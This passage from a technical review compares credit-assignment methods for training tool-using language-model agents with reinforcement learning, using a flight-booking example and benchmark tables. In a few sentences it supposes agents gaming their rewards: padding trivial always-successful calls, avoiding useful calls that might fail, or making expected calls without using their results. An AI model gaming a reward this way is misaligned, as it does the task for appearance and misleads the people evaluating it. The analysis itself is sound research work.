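Without the second booking, the wrong one would keep its match and earn 0.8. A soft version also exists that uses optimal transport to spread the credit for one reference call over several similar calls.

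If a turn has several calls, its reward $r_t$ is the average of their scores, which removes the incentive to book three dates at once. Booking them one after another still carries no penalty when $\lambda$ is 0. The wrong booking in the table leaves the customer with two tickets, but the trajectory's total is as high as it would be without it. When Qu and colleagues raised $\lambda$, a larger share of calls was useful, but the agent solved slightly fewer sub-questions.

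The final turn has no call, and its reward is the F1 overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. MatchTIR then computes two advantages for attempt $i$ and adds them:

$$A_{i,t}=\underbrace{\frac{R_i-\text{mean}_j(R_j)}{\text{std}_j(R_j)}}_{\text{trajectory}}+\underbrace{\frac{R_{i,t}-\text{mean}_j(R_{j,t})}{\text{std}_j(R_{j,t})}}_{\text{turn}},\qquad R_i=\sum_{k} r_{i,k},\quad R_{i,t}=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_{i,k}$$

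The return $R_{i,t}$ sums the rewards from turn $t$ onward, discounted by $\gamma = 0.9$ per turn. All reasoning and call tokens in a turn get the same $A_{i,t}$.

In the flight example, this doesn't distinguish the search from the booking. Suppose a closing message earns 1 after a right booking and 0 after a wrong one. From the search onwards, the successful attempts have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the failed ones have 1 + 0.72 + 0 = 1.72. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, and the trajectory advantage adds the same again. The correct search therefore gets −2 in the failed attempts, the same as the wrong booking, even though the search itself had a perfect score.

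The method does better when the attempts fail in different places. If one of the two failed attempts also searches with the wrong tool and earns nothing on any turn, the other failed attempt gets −0.18 for its correct search and −0.56 for its wrong booking. How informative a turn-level advantage is therefore depends on how much the attempts vary. The method also compares turn 5 of one attempt with turn 5 of another, even if the agents were doing different things at that point.

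Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on FTRL and tested them on FTRL, BFCL and ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that require a chain of tool calls. The table gives average scores over the three:

| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.78 | 33.99 |
| GRPO, reward for the outcome only | 31.32 | 34.92 |
| GRPO, ToolRL's score for the whole trajectory | 31.82 | 35.36 |
| MatchTIR, soft | 34.45 | 38.54 |
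| MatchTIR, hard | 36.07 | 39.92 |

The hard version gained 4.8 and 5.0 points over the outcome reward. ToolRL's scoring method gained only about half a point when Qu and colleagues applied it to whole trajectories. When they trained on single turns, as in the original method, both models scored lower than before training.

Qu and colleagues think the soft version does worse because it gives credit to calls that are nearly right but would fail in practice, and they describe the hard version as a binary signal. But the hard version also gives the wrong booking 0.8, so the difference must come from how the two versions divide credit among repeated calls.

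An ablation with the larger model on FTRL separates the rewards from the way they turn into advantages:

| Reward | Trajectory advantage | Turn advantage | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 34.63 | – | – |
| Calls only | 36.16 | 34.52 | 36.96 |
| Calls and outcome | 36.86 | 36.40 | 39.28 |

Nearly half of the 4.65-point gain comes from adding the call scores to the trajectory's total, which still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. The turn advantage alone did slightly worse than the trajectory advantage with the same rewards, and only combining the two did clearly better. Adding the two advantages also makes the updates larger relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which the ablation doesn't control for.

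The improvement over the untrained models was largest on tasks that need 8 to 11 calls, where the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.0 to 45.4, compared with a rise from 28.6 to 30.5 on tasks that need one to three calls. This fits the idea that long tasks need finer credit, but Qu and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for GRPO.

Matching solves one of the problems with imitation by ignoring the order of calls. The travel agent's five lookups get full marks in any of their 120 orders. Matching ignores order even where it matters, although an agent that books before searching would probably get the arguments wrong and lose marks for that. It still penalizes other valid choices, giving zero to a different tool that returns the same fact.

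Qu and colleagues avoid search engines because many different queries can be equally good. They also acknowledge that open-ended research tasks may have no reference calls to match.

On long tasks, the reward for matching the reference calls can outweigh the reward for the result. With eight reference calls, an agent can earn up to 8 points for its calls and only 1 for its answer. It could learn to make the expected calls without using what they return. In the table above, leaving the outcome out of the reward lowers the score by 2.3 points.

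### What a successful execution shows

Executing a call is a way to score it without a reference. If the tool returns an error, something was wrong with the call or the situation. If it returns a result, the tool exists, it accepts the format of the arguments, and the agent had permission to use it.

Successful execution doesn't show that a call was the right one. In all four attempts, the flight search returns a list and the booking returns a confirmation, so both calls count as successful. A booking for the wrong date also succeeds, because the date is valid and the airline doesn't know when the customer wants to fly. Since all four attempts score the same, GRPO gives every call an advantage of 0.

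Execution feedback, which separates failed calls from successful ones, is more useful for training models that still make many invalid calls than for training agents whose calls almost always run. Qu and colleagues counted 1,444 calls by the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, of which 85% failed. After training with MatchTIR, the model made 1,297 calls, of which 72% failed.

One baseline in *MatchTIR* suggests how large the benefit is. It comes from the work that introduced FTRL, and *MatchTIR* describes its reward as the number of successful calls divided by the number of attempted calls. Applied to whole trajectories, this reward scored 33.82 at 4 billion parameters and 36.61 at 8 billion, which is 2.5 and 1.7 points above the outcome reward and about 2 to 3 points below MatchTIR. The gain may not come from execution alone, since *HiDiffTIR* (2026), which uses the same baseline, says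 the reward also covers how completely the agent did the task. The reward is also a single ratio for the whole attempt, so it can't distinguish one call from another.

If a scorer only checks for errors, an agent can easily raise its ratio of successful calls by asking for the time or listing the available airports, since these calls always succeed. It may also avoid useful calls that might fail, such as opening a file to find out whether it exists. Feng and colleagues, whose method comes next, give execution feedback little weight, with a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action and a reward of 10 for completing the task.

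A better check would look at the effect of a call, for example by comparing the new booking with the customer's request. This would catch the wrong date and accept any valid way of making the right booking. But someone would have to specify the correct effect, so the check would still need a kind of reference.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as a particular web page or room. After the attempts are complete, GiGPO (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*) puts all the actions taken from a state $s$ into a group $G(s)$. An attempt that returns to $s$ contributes to the group more than once. GiGPO needs neither a reference for each call nor a judgment about what the tool returned.

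For each action, GiGPO computes the discounted return $R_t$ from that step onwards and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}=\frac{R_{i,t}-\text{mean}\big(G(s)\big)}{F},\qquad A_{i,t}=A^{\text{episode}}_i+\omega\,A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}$$

The mean is over the returns in the group. $F$ is either their standard deviation or 1, and $A^{\text{episode}}_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage with the same choice of $F$. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 and the discount to 0.95.

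They illustrate this with a page of search results on WebShop. One agent clicks on the wrong product, goes back, clicks on the right one and succeeds. Another moves to the next page of results and fails. All three actions start from the same page. Clicking on the right product has the highest return, clicking on the wrong one has a slightly lower return because success came later, and moving to the next page has a return of zero.

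In the flight example, all four attempts reach the same flight list. With $F$ as the standard deviation, the wrong booking gets −1 from this group and −1 from the episode, for a total of −2. But all four attempts also start from the same state, so their identical searches form a group too. The returns in that group depend entirely on the later bookings, so the search also gets −2 in the failed attempts.

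GiGPO penalizes the steps after a mistake less than the mistake itself. Suppose the agent then emails the confirmation to the customer. Only the two failed attempts reach the state with the wrong confirmation, and both have a return of zero, so the email's step-level advantage is 0. Its total advantage is −1, compared with −2 for the booking. To avoid penalizing the search as well, the method would need an estimate of how often the flight list leads to success. CARL gets this estimate by branching, and PPO by training a value model.

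The measured gains are still large. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with Qwen2.5 models:

| Benchmark and model | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO, $F$ = std | GiGPO, $F$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 51.5 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| WebShop, 7B | 68.7 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 75.2 |

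GiGPO gained about 13 to 14 points over GRPO on ALFWorld and 7 to 11 on WebShop. The standard deviations across runs were at most 5.2 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. GiGPO also improved DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, from 66.1% to 75.0% on WebShop with the smaller model. When Feng and colleagues removed either the step-level or the episode-level advantage, success dropped substantially.

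The extra computation takes about half a second of a six-minute training step. Feng and colleagues put this at under 0.002% of the time, but their timings give about 0.15%. The agent also has no separate score to optimize, because all the rewards come from completing the task and avoiding invalid actions.

GiGPO depends on states repeating. Both benchmarks make this more likely by listing the permitted actions at each step, which limits how far attempts can diverge. On ALFWorld, groups with only one action stayed below 35% of the total throughout training. Early on, more than a fifth of groups contained at least ten actions, mostly because the agent went in circles or tried invalid actions. By the end, most groups had six to eight, which suggests that all eight attempts were following much the same route. But a large group isn't necessarily informative. If all its actions are the same, any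 differences in return come from what happened later.

Agents that use search engines, databases or code interpreters may rarely see exactly the same state twice. If the price of one ticket changes between attempts, the four flight lists are no longer identical. Each booking is then alone in its group, so its return equals the group mean and its step-level advantage is 0.

Feng and colleagues write that GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO if no states repeat. Their formulas don't quite support this, because the starting state is always shared. If the four flight lists were all different, the correct search would still get −2 and the wrong booking only −1, so the credit would be worse than under GRPO. This matters less in an attempt with 50 steps, where it affects only the first step.

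They suggest treating similar states as equal, for instance by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of the text). *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) allows for this by writing GiGPO with a function that determines whether two states count as the same. For the flight lists, the function should ignore a small change in price but not a change of route. If it matches states that differ too much, GiGPO will compare actions from situations that call for different choices.

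### Reruns on smaller models

Zhao and colleagues reran ToolRL and MatchTIR as baselines for their method, ToolOPD. They trained small Qwen3 models on FTRL and tested them on the same three benchmarks that Qu and colleagues used. For the smallest model, the middle columns show the share of FTRL sub-questions it solved and the share of its calls that solved a sub-question.

| Training | 0.6B, average | 0.6B, sub-questions solved | 0.6B, useful calls | 1.7B, average |
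|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 8.5 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| GRPO | 13.2 | 13.7 | 25.4 | 19.9 |
| ToolRL | 13.1 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| MatchTIR | 12.8 | 14.9 | 18.9 | 18.1 |

On average, neither per-call method beat GRPO at 0.6 billion parameters, and MatchTIR did no better than no training. All three methods taught the model to solve more sub-questions. The per-call rewards did this more than GRPO, but they also led to many more useless calls. The FTRL score averages the share of sub-questions solved, the share of calls that were useful and the F1 of the two, so these changes largely cancel out.

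We can't learn much about credit assignment from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Of BFCL's 200 basic multi-turn tasks, the untrained model solved eight and the three trained versions solved between five and eight. If a model can't work out which date the customer wants, penalizing the wrong date more precisely won't help. The result does count against the hope that partial credit helps most where complete success is rare, because this model rarely succeeds completely.

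The results at 1.7 billion parameters are harder to dismiss because that model had room to improve. GRPO improved it by 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 for MatchTIR and 0.2 for ToolRL. This contradicts the ranking that Qu and colleagues found at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Model size may explain the difference, because MatchTIR was also the strongest baseline when Du and colleagues tested PACT at 4 billion.

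The settings may matter just as much. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, and this applies to both Qu and colleagues' GRPO baseline and Zhao and colleagues' version of MatchTIR. Both groups trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain GRPO, but it scored 37.3% on ToolHop in one case and 30.0% in the other. That difference is bigger than the one either group found between GRPO and MatchTIR on that benchmark.

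## Estimating each call's credit with hindsight

Comparing returns still penalized the flight agent's correct search for the later booking mistake. Hindsight methods instead compute a call's probability twice, once from what the agent knew at the time and once with information from the finished attempt, and treat the change as evidence of how much the call contributed to the result. If knowing the result doesn't change the search's probability, the search probably didn't determine the result.

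### How an outcome changes the probability of a call

The idea comes from Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, who developed it for reinforcement learning in general. Consider all attempts that pass through context $c$ and end in outcome $O$, and let $h(a\mid c,O)$ be the share of them in which the agent took action $a$ at that point. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a\mid c,O)}{\pi(a\mid c)}=\frac{P(O\mid c,a)}{P(O\mid c)}$$

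The ratio is above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely, below 1 if less likely, and 1 if it made no difference. When success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the action's advantage is the chance of success before the action times (the ratio for success − 1).

Suppose the flight agent always runs the same search and then books the right or wrong date with equal probability. Every successful attempt books the right date, so that booking's ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 and its advantage is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The wrong date never occurs in a successful attempt, so its ratio is 0 and its advantage is −0.5. The search is equally common in successful and failed attempts, so its ratio is 1 and its advantage is 0, whereas GiGPO and MatchTIR gave it −2 in the failed attempts.

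Estimating $h$ is the hard part. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the action from the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced a shortcut called HCAPO, which adds the outcome to the language model's prompt and computes the call's new probability. But the identity requires exact conditional probabilities, as *TreeHCA* (2026) points out, and a prompted model may not provide them.

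In practice, HCAPO also replaces the ratio with each call's hindsight probability divided by the average over the attempt, so a call that was nearly certain all along can look important. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) scores each call with and without the final observation. If the search has a probability of 0.95 either way, and the observation raises the right booking from 0.5 to 0.95, HCAPO gives both calls the same weight, while RELACE gives the booking almost twice as much as the search.

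RELACE then multiplies the attempt's final reward by these weights and compares the results among actions from the same state, as GiGPO does. In a failed attempt with a reward of 0, every product is 0, so the correct search still scores lower than the identical search in a successful attempt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE reached 96.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop, about 5.5 points above GiGPO on each. But the GiGPO scores come from another paper and are 4 to 6 points higher than those Feng and colleagues reported, so GiGPO's results vary between papers by about as much as RELACE's gain over it.

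*GraphHCA* (2026) estimates credit without prompting. It pools many attempts into a graph of states and estimates the success rate from each state. A step's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate after it to the rate before it. The search correctly gets log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The derivation assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The estimates also depend on attempts sharing states, which is a weakness of GiGPO too.

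Including a failure in the prompt can raise or lower a call's probability. The wrong date should become more likely if the model treats the failure as evidence about what the agent did, as in the identity above, but less likely if the model treats it as a warning. The methods below all rely on the second effect. They show the teacher advice, a diagnosis or a successful attempt, then check whether the student's call still looks sensible. They don't estimate the ratio in the identity, so its guarantee doesn't apply to them.

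### ToolOPD

Zhao and colleagues have a frozen teacher model read the whole trajectory and its outcome after each attempt, then write a one-line rule stating what made the attempt succeed or how to avoid the failure. In one ALFWorld example, the agent took 24 steps to put a clean cup in a microwave, many of them spent re-examining things. The teacher's rule was "Verify and clean objects before placing them in appliances."

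The teacher then scores the student's calls with and without the rule, $z$, in its context. For token $a_k$ of a call, the shift is

$$\Delta_k=\log\pi_T(a_k\mid c_k,z)-\log\pi_T(a_k\mid c_k)$$

where $c_k$ includes the earlier tokens of the call. The outcome sets a sign $d$, which is +1 after a success and −1 after a failure. The call's credit is the average over its $L$ tokens:

$$H=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\max\big(0,\ 2\,\text{sigmoid}(\beta d\Delta_k)-1\big)$$

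A token therefore counts only if the rule makes it more likely after a success or less likely after a failure. The constant $\beta$ is 5 or 10, depending on the benchmark.

Suppose the rule for the failed flight attempt is to check the date against the customer's request, and that it lowers the teacher's probability for each of the date's four tokens from 0.8 to 0.2. With $\beta=5$, each of these tokens scores almost 1. If the rule leaves the probabilities of the booking's other 16 tokens unchanged, the call's credit is about 4/20 = 0.2. The search gets 0 if the rule doesn't change its token probabilities. Averaging over tokens makes the credit depend on the call's length, so the same mistake in a 40-token booking would get about 0.1.

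The credit multiplies a distillation loss on the call's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{\text{action tokens}} H\,(r\log r-r+1),\qquad r=\frac{\pi_T(a_k\mid c_k,z)}{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid c_k)}$$

where $N_A$ is the number of action tokens in the batch. Zhao and colleagues limit how extreme $r$ can get, and add this loss to GRPO with a coefficient between 0.001 and 0.03. The GRPO part still gives the correct search −1 in a failed attempt. Hindsight adds a second signal without correcting the first.

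The second signal is also lopsided. If the code differentiates the loss as written, the loss encourages good calls much more strongly than it discourages bad ones, because the push on a token's log-probability is proportional to $r\log r$. When the student gives the wrong date a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.2, $r\log r$ is −0.33. If the teacher is surer that the date is wrong and gives it 0.01, the value is only −0.05. For a token that the student gives 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.6, it is +10.8.

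The teacher in the experiments was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been through GRPO. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over task types for ALFWorld and over seven datasets for search questions:

| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.4 | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| 0.6B, plain distillation | 29.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.6B, GRPO | 17.5 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
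| 0.6B, ToolOPD | 56.9 | 58.6 | 32.4 |
| 1.7B, plain distillation | 33.5 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 41.4 | 40.6 | 40.8 |
| 1.7B, ToolOPD | 62.6 | 55.7 | 42.6 |

The gains are large on ALFWorld and WebShop, where both students overtook their teacher, and small on search questions.

Most of the improvement on ALFWorld comes from distillation on action tokens rather than from hindsight. In an ablation with the smaller student, GRPO alone solved 14.8% of all tasks. Adding distillation with equal weights and no rule raised this to 53.9%. Showing the teacher the rule gave 54.7%, and weighting by credit gave 59.4%. Hindsight therefore accounts for 5.5 points of the 44.6-point improvement. All four rates match whole numbers of successes in 128 episodes. If that was the sample size, a difference of 5.5 points is within one standard error.

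No ablation isolates the action mask either, because every ablated version with distillation applied it only to action tokens. Plain distillation covers all tokens and scored far lower, but it also lacked the GRPO reward. A fair test would add all-token distillation to GRPO and compare the score with the 53.9%.

ToolOPD beat GRPO, ToolRL and MatchTIR on average across the three tool-use benchmarks where Zhao and colleagues reran ToolRL and MatchTIR. It averaged 16.8 with the smaller student and 22.2 with the larger one, compared with 13.2 and 19.9 for GRPO. It also avoided making large numbers of useless calls. On FTRL, 42.7% of the smaller student's calls solved a sub-question, compared with 25.4% under GRPO. ToolOPD takes about four times as long as GRPO per training token, but it reached the same FTRL score in slightly fewer GPU hours (18.2 against 19.5).

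### How concentrated is the credit?

Zhao and colleagues report that on ALFWorld, the 20% of turns that receive the most credit account for 74.2% of the total. They conclude that a few critical actions decide the outcome, and that uniform distillation wastes effort on the rest.

However, this calculation measures credit with $H$, the method's own estimate, which would look concentrated even if it were mostly noise. If we draw random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero and replace the negative ones with zero, the top fifth hold about 70% of the total. ToolOPD averages its scores over tokens, so they won't follow this distribution exactly, but the 74.2% figure doesn't show that the method found the right turns. CARL's measurements are better evidence for the general claim, because Shen and colleagues tried alternative turns and observed what happened.

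A second experiment kept each trajectory fixed but gave the teacher the opposite outcome. The credit changed by more than 0.01 in 16 of 29 turns on ALFWorld, 3 of 12 on WebShop and 4 of 8 on search questions. The samples are small, and changes are also expected because reversing the outcome flips the sign $d$ and makes the teacher write a new rule.

Zhao and colleagues also found that 53.5% of the rule's total effect on token probabilities went against the outcome, making tokens less likely after a success or more likely after a failure. They treat this as harmful supervision that their method removes, but some of it may be correct. A good rule for the failed flight attempt could well make the search more likely, and ToolOPD would set that signal to zero because the attempt failed.

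### Why a full demonstration can mislead the teacher

A developer could show the teacher a complete successful attempt instead of the summary. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with extra information in its context. They trained agents on WebShop and on the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent handles orders for simulated customers. They also tested the retail agents on τ-bench's airline tasks.

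Training with the demonstration made the agents worse than no training. The success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 27.2% to 22.5% on the retail tasks and from 21.8% to 17.4% on WebShop. The success rate of a 30-billion-parameter model fell by about 7 percentage points on both.

Liu and colleagues argue that the teacher favours whatever the demonstration did, even where the student's situation is different. Suppose the demonstration books flight 512 because its search returned that flight, but the student hasn't searched yet. The teacher may still give the number 512 a high probability, and the student would learn to guess flight numbers. Liu and colleagues don't measure this copying directly. But when they replaced the demonstration with the tool's response to the student's own call and kept the same loss, success on the retail tasks rose to 30.4%, so self-distillation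 itself isn't the problem.

Their method, HINT, gives the teacher hindsight without showing it the later actions. After an attempt, the model itself reads the full trajectory and outcome and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher then scores the student's original tokens using the history up to that turn, the tool's response, the outcome and the diagnosis. The loss covers reasoning as well as calls. It averages the divergence within each turn and then over the turns that have a diagnosis, so long turns don't count more than short ones.

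Most of the improvement comes from including the diagnosis in the teacher's context. With only the outcome added, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 28.2% on the retail tasks, barely above the untrained model. With only the diagnosis it scored 33.9%, and with everything 34.9%. This suggests that methods that add just the outcome to the prompt may not help much, although they use the resulting probabilities as weights and don't train the student to match them.

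### One reward per turn or a target for every token

The same diagnoses can train the model in different ways, and Liu and colleagues compare three. The first imitates the corrected call that the diagnosis may include. The second condenses the divergence between teacher and student into one reward per turn and uses it for reinforcement learning. HINT trains the student to match the teacher at every token. The table gives success rates in percent for the 4-billion-parameter model:

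| Training | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| Imitating the corrected call | 29.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| One reward per turn | 31.4 | 17.5 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 19.6 | 68.8 |

Condensing the signal to one number per turn lowers performance by 2 to 9 points, which is evidence against the idea that the turn or call is always the best unit for credit. But the per-turn version had only one training run, and a divergence is an awkward basis for a reward because it measures how much two models disagree. Scoring turns better might narrow the gap.

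HINT's lead over GRPO is modest, and Liu and colleagues call the margins on τ-bench small. But HINT needs one attempt per task while GRPO uses eight, and on the retail tasks it took about half as many GPU hours.

An analysis of turns where the agent chose the wrong tool shows what a single score would hide. In one case, the agent invented a customer's name and used it in a lookup, and the tool replied only that it couldn't find the user. The table shows how the divergence was distributed over all such turns, in percent:

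| What the teacher knows | Tool name | Arguments | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's response | 2.2 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| HINT's full context | 37.6 | 9.1 | 53.3 |

A teacher given only the error message corrects the invented name, while one given the diagnosis corrects the choice of tool. The call's total share of the divergence is similar in the two cases, at 42.0% and 46.7% respectively. A scheme that gives each call one number could therefore treat the two corrections as nearly the same, although only the second addresses the actual mistake. In both cases, more than half of the divergence is on the reasoning, which a mask that kept only the call would discard.

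The diagnoses are often wrong. One of the researchers checked 75 of them and judged 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, 17.3% incorrect and 14.7% empty or unusable. Some attribute an earlier mistake to the latest turn, which hindsight should prevent. Wrong diagnoses probably explain why imitating the corrected calls works worst, since that method turns a wrong diagnosis into a training target, whereas in HINT it only affects how the teacher scores one turn.

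### An agent that stopped using its tools

Direct self-distillation can also fail in a way that an average score hides. Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on airline customer service and tested it on 20 new tasks, with 12 attempts at each. In 13 of the tasks, the agent has to change something, such as making or cancelling a booking. Another four only ask for information. The table gives success rates in percent:

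| Training | All tasks | Changing something | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 43.8 | 26.9 | 68.8 |
| Direct self-distillation | 31.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| GRPO | 58.3 | 41.0 | 91.7 |
| SGCD (their remedy) | 61.7 | 44.9 | 93.8 |

Self-distillation with SDPO, a published method, ended at 0.317, compared with 0.583 for GRPO. An agent that never changed anything could score at most 0.35, by solving the seven tasks that required no changes. The self-distilled agent had become almost exactly this kind of agent. During training, the number of tool calls in its successful information-only attempts fell from 2.5 to zero, so it got better at answering easy questions but lost the ability to book a flight.

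Ding and colleagues suggest that the teacher sometimes favours answering directly over calling a tool. A distillation loss moves the student towards the teacher whether or not this earns a reward, so nothing stops the student from learning the same preference. They acknowledge that the behaviour alone doesn't prove this. The comparison with GRPO is also uneven. The self-distillation run used a different training recipe and was scored at step 300, while the GRPO run was scored at step 120 and had a penalty for drifting from the supervised model.

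HINT also uses direct self-distillation, and it improved agents on similar tasks. Its written diagnoses or the length of training may explain the difference. One pass through HINT's 500 retail tasks takes only about 31 updates, which may be too few for a slow collapse to show.

### Hindsight as a limit on the size of the update

Ding and colleagues propose a remedy called Sibling-Guided Credit Distillation (SGCD), in which the reward determines the direction of every update and hindsight affects only its size. The student model attempts each task eight times, and SGCD keeps the task only if some attempts succeed and some fail. An outside language model compares the attempts and writes a step-by-step account of which actions helped and where the failures went wrong. The student model then scores its own tokens with and without this account.

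Where the two distributions differ most, SGCD increases the GRPO advantage:

$$\hat A_t=A\,W_t,\qquad W_t=\text{clip}(1+s_t,\,1,\,2)$$

The value $s_t$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the divergence at token $t$. When the divergence jumps, the following tokens can share the same value, so a stretch with one value may include both reasoning and a call. No gradient passes through the weights, which are treated as constants, so the student is never trained to match the teacher. A poor account can at most double an update that the reward already supports.

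This safety limits what the method can achieve. In the failed flight attempt, every token starts at −1. If SGCD finds exactly the four date tokens, each gets −2 and their share of the total weight rises from 1% to 2%, but the correct search stays at −1.

Ding and colleagues' main test is AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks carried out through simulated apps. The table shows the percentage of goals completed:

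| Training | Normal test (168 tasks) | Harder test (417 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 11.3 |
| GRPO | 42.9 | 24.7 |
| SGCD | 45.6 | 27.0 |
| SGCD, no account of the attempts | 44.0 | 25.4 |
| SGCD, same average weight on every token | 43.8 | 25.3 |
| Direct self-distillation added to the reward | 38.2 | 20.6 |

SGCD gains 2.7 and 2.3 points over GRPO, each less than one standard error if we treat the test results as independent. Each method also had only one training run on AppWorld, so the gains could come from chance differences in training.

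The two recipes also differ in that only GRPO penalizes drift from a reference model and only SGCD discards tasks on which all attempts succeed or all fail, so the version with the same weight everywhere is a better control. Using hindsight to place the extra weight scores 1.8 points higher than that version on the normal test, or about three tasks. The direct self-distillation result is consistent with the earlier collapse, but Ding and colleagues didn't tune the self-distillation version and no longer have its loss coefficient.

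On the airline tasks, three SGCD runs averaged 0.615, compared with 0.583 for a single GRPO run. The SGCD runs agreed closely, but we can't tell from one run how much GRPO varies, and Ding and colleagues don't claim that the difference is significant.

### StepOPSD

*StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) also uses the reward to set the direction, but its unit is the agent's step. A step contains only the action on ALFWorld, but on search questions it also includes the reasoning, because that is where the agent works out what to look for.

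The hindsight is a successful attempt from the same GRPO group, which the teacher sees when it scores a failed one. If no attempt succeeded, the teacher learns only that the attempt failed. The teacher is a copy of the student from up to ten training steps earlier. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probability for a token, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A=(1-\lambda)A+\lambda wA,\qquad w=\text{clip}\big(2\,\text{sigmoid}(\text{sign}(A)\Delta),\,1-\alpha,\,1+\alpha\big)$$

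If the teacher assigns the wrong date a lower probability than the student did, the penalty on it grows. Showing the teacher a whole successful attempt hurt Liu and colleagues' agents, but here the student doesn't have to match the teacher, so any copying has much less effect.

StepOPSD then rescales the changes so that each step gets the same average amount, which stops a long step from dominating a short one. It also adjusts the correct search as much as the wrong booking. Zhang and colleagues defend this as the natural assumption when there are no rewards within an attempt, but it conflicts with their argument that one or two decisions usually determine success. ToolOPD would give the booking most of the credit.

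The results are mixed. The table gives average scores in percent for two models, with SDAR, a method that adds token-level self-distillation to GRPO, as the main rival:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 3B | Search, 1.7B | Search, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.1 | 70.0 | 40.8 | 42.6 |
| SDAR | 53.9 | 84.4 | 41.9 | 43.4 |
| StepOPSD, $\lambda=0.05$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 56.3 | 73.4 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
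| StepOPSD, $\lambda=0.2$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 43.8 | 69.5 | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| StepOPSD, $\lambda=0.2$, $\alpha=0.05$ | – | 83.6 | – | – |

Another search run with the larger model, using 0.05 for both settings, has a published average of 45.7, but its scores on the seven datasets average 44.5. Simply adding a self-distillation loss to GRPO gave 44.6.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the differences between settings that tighter clipping helps everywhere and that the best $\lambda$ depends on the task. The formula makes this hard to believe. With $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.2, it multiplies an advantage by a factor between 0.96 and 1.04, and $\lambda$ falls to zero over the first 50 of 150 training steps. Lowering either setting to 0.05 narrows the range to between 0.99 and 1.01. Yet on ALFWorld with the larger model, the two versions with this narrower range scored 73.4% and 83.6%. Unless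 the rescaling makes the changes much larger, this 10-point gap probably comes from chance variation between training runs.

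## Averaging the loss over a call and dividing credit inside it

After a method assigns credit to each call, the loss must still spread that credit over the call's tokens. How the loss is averaged over the call and how credit is divided among its tokens both affect what the model learns.

### What a per-call average changes

In the flight example, a token average gives the 20-token booking twice the weight of the 10-token search. A call average takes the mean within each call first, so it weights the two equally. If the search were paired with a call that writes a 500-token file, the file call would have 98% of the weight under the token average.

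Weighting calls equally biases the gradient, as other unequal weights on tokens do, because it divides a long call's summed token loss by a larger number than a short call's. Averaging over tokens avoids this bias by dividing every call's sum by the same number. The bias may still be worth accepting, since one very long call could otherwise dominate a batch.

A call average can also reduce the weight of the decisive tokens within a call. It fixes the call's total weight regardless of length, so each added token leaves less for the others. The date's four tokens have 13.3% of the weight under the token average (4 of 30) but only 10% under the call average, where each booking token counts for 1/40. If the booking needed another 20 tokens of brackets and argument names, the date's share would fall to 8% under the token average and 5% under the call average.

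### How FACTOR assigns credit

FACTOR (Ma et al., August 2026) averages the loss over each call and has separate rules for how much credit an action gets and which of its tokens receive it. It builds on SERL, which multiplies each token's advantage by a factor from a hindsight teacher. SERL's factors don't have to average to 1 within an action, so they can unintentionally change the action's total credit. In a sample of 9,600 actions, the average factor within an action typically differed from 1 by 6.7%, and it differed by more than 10% for 28% of actions.

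FACTOR first estimates the value $V(x_t)$ of each state, meaning the expected reward from there on. An action's credit is its immediate reward plus the change in value:

$$A^\star_t=r_t+V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)$$

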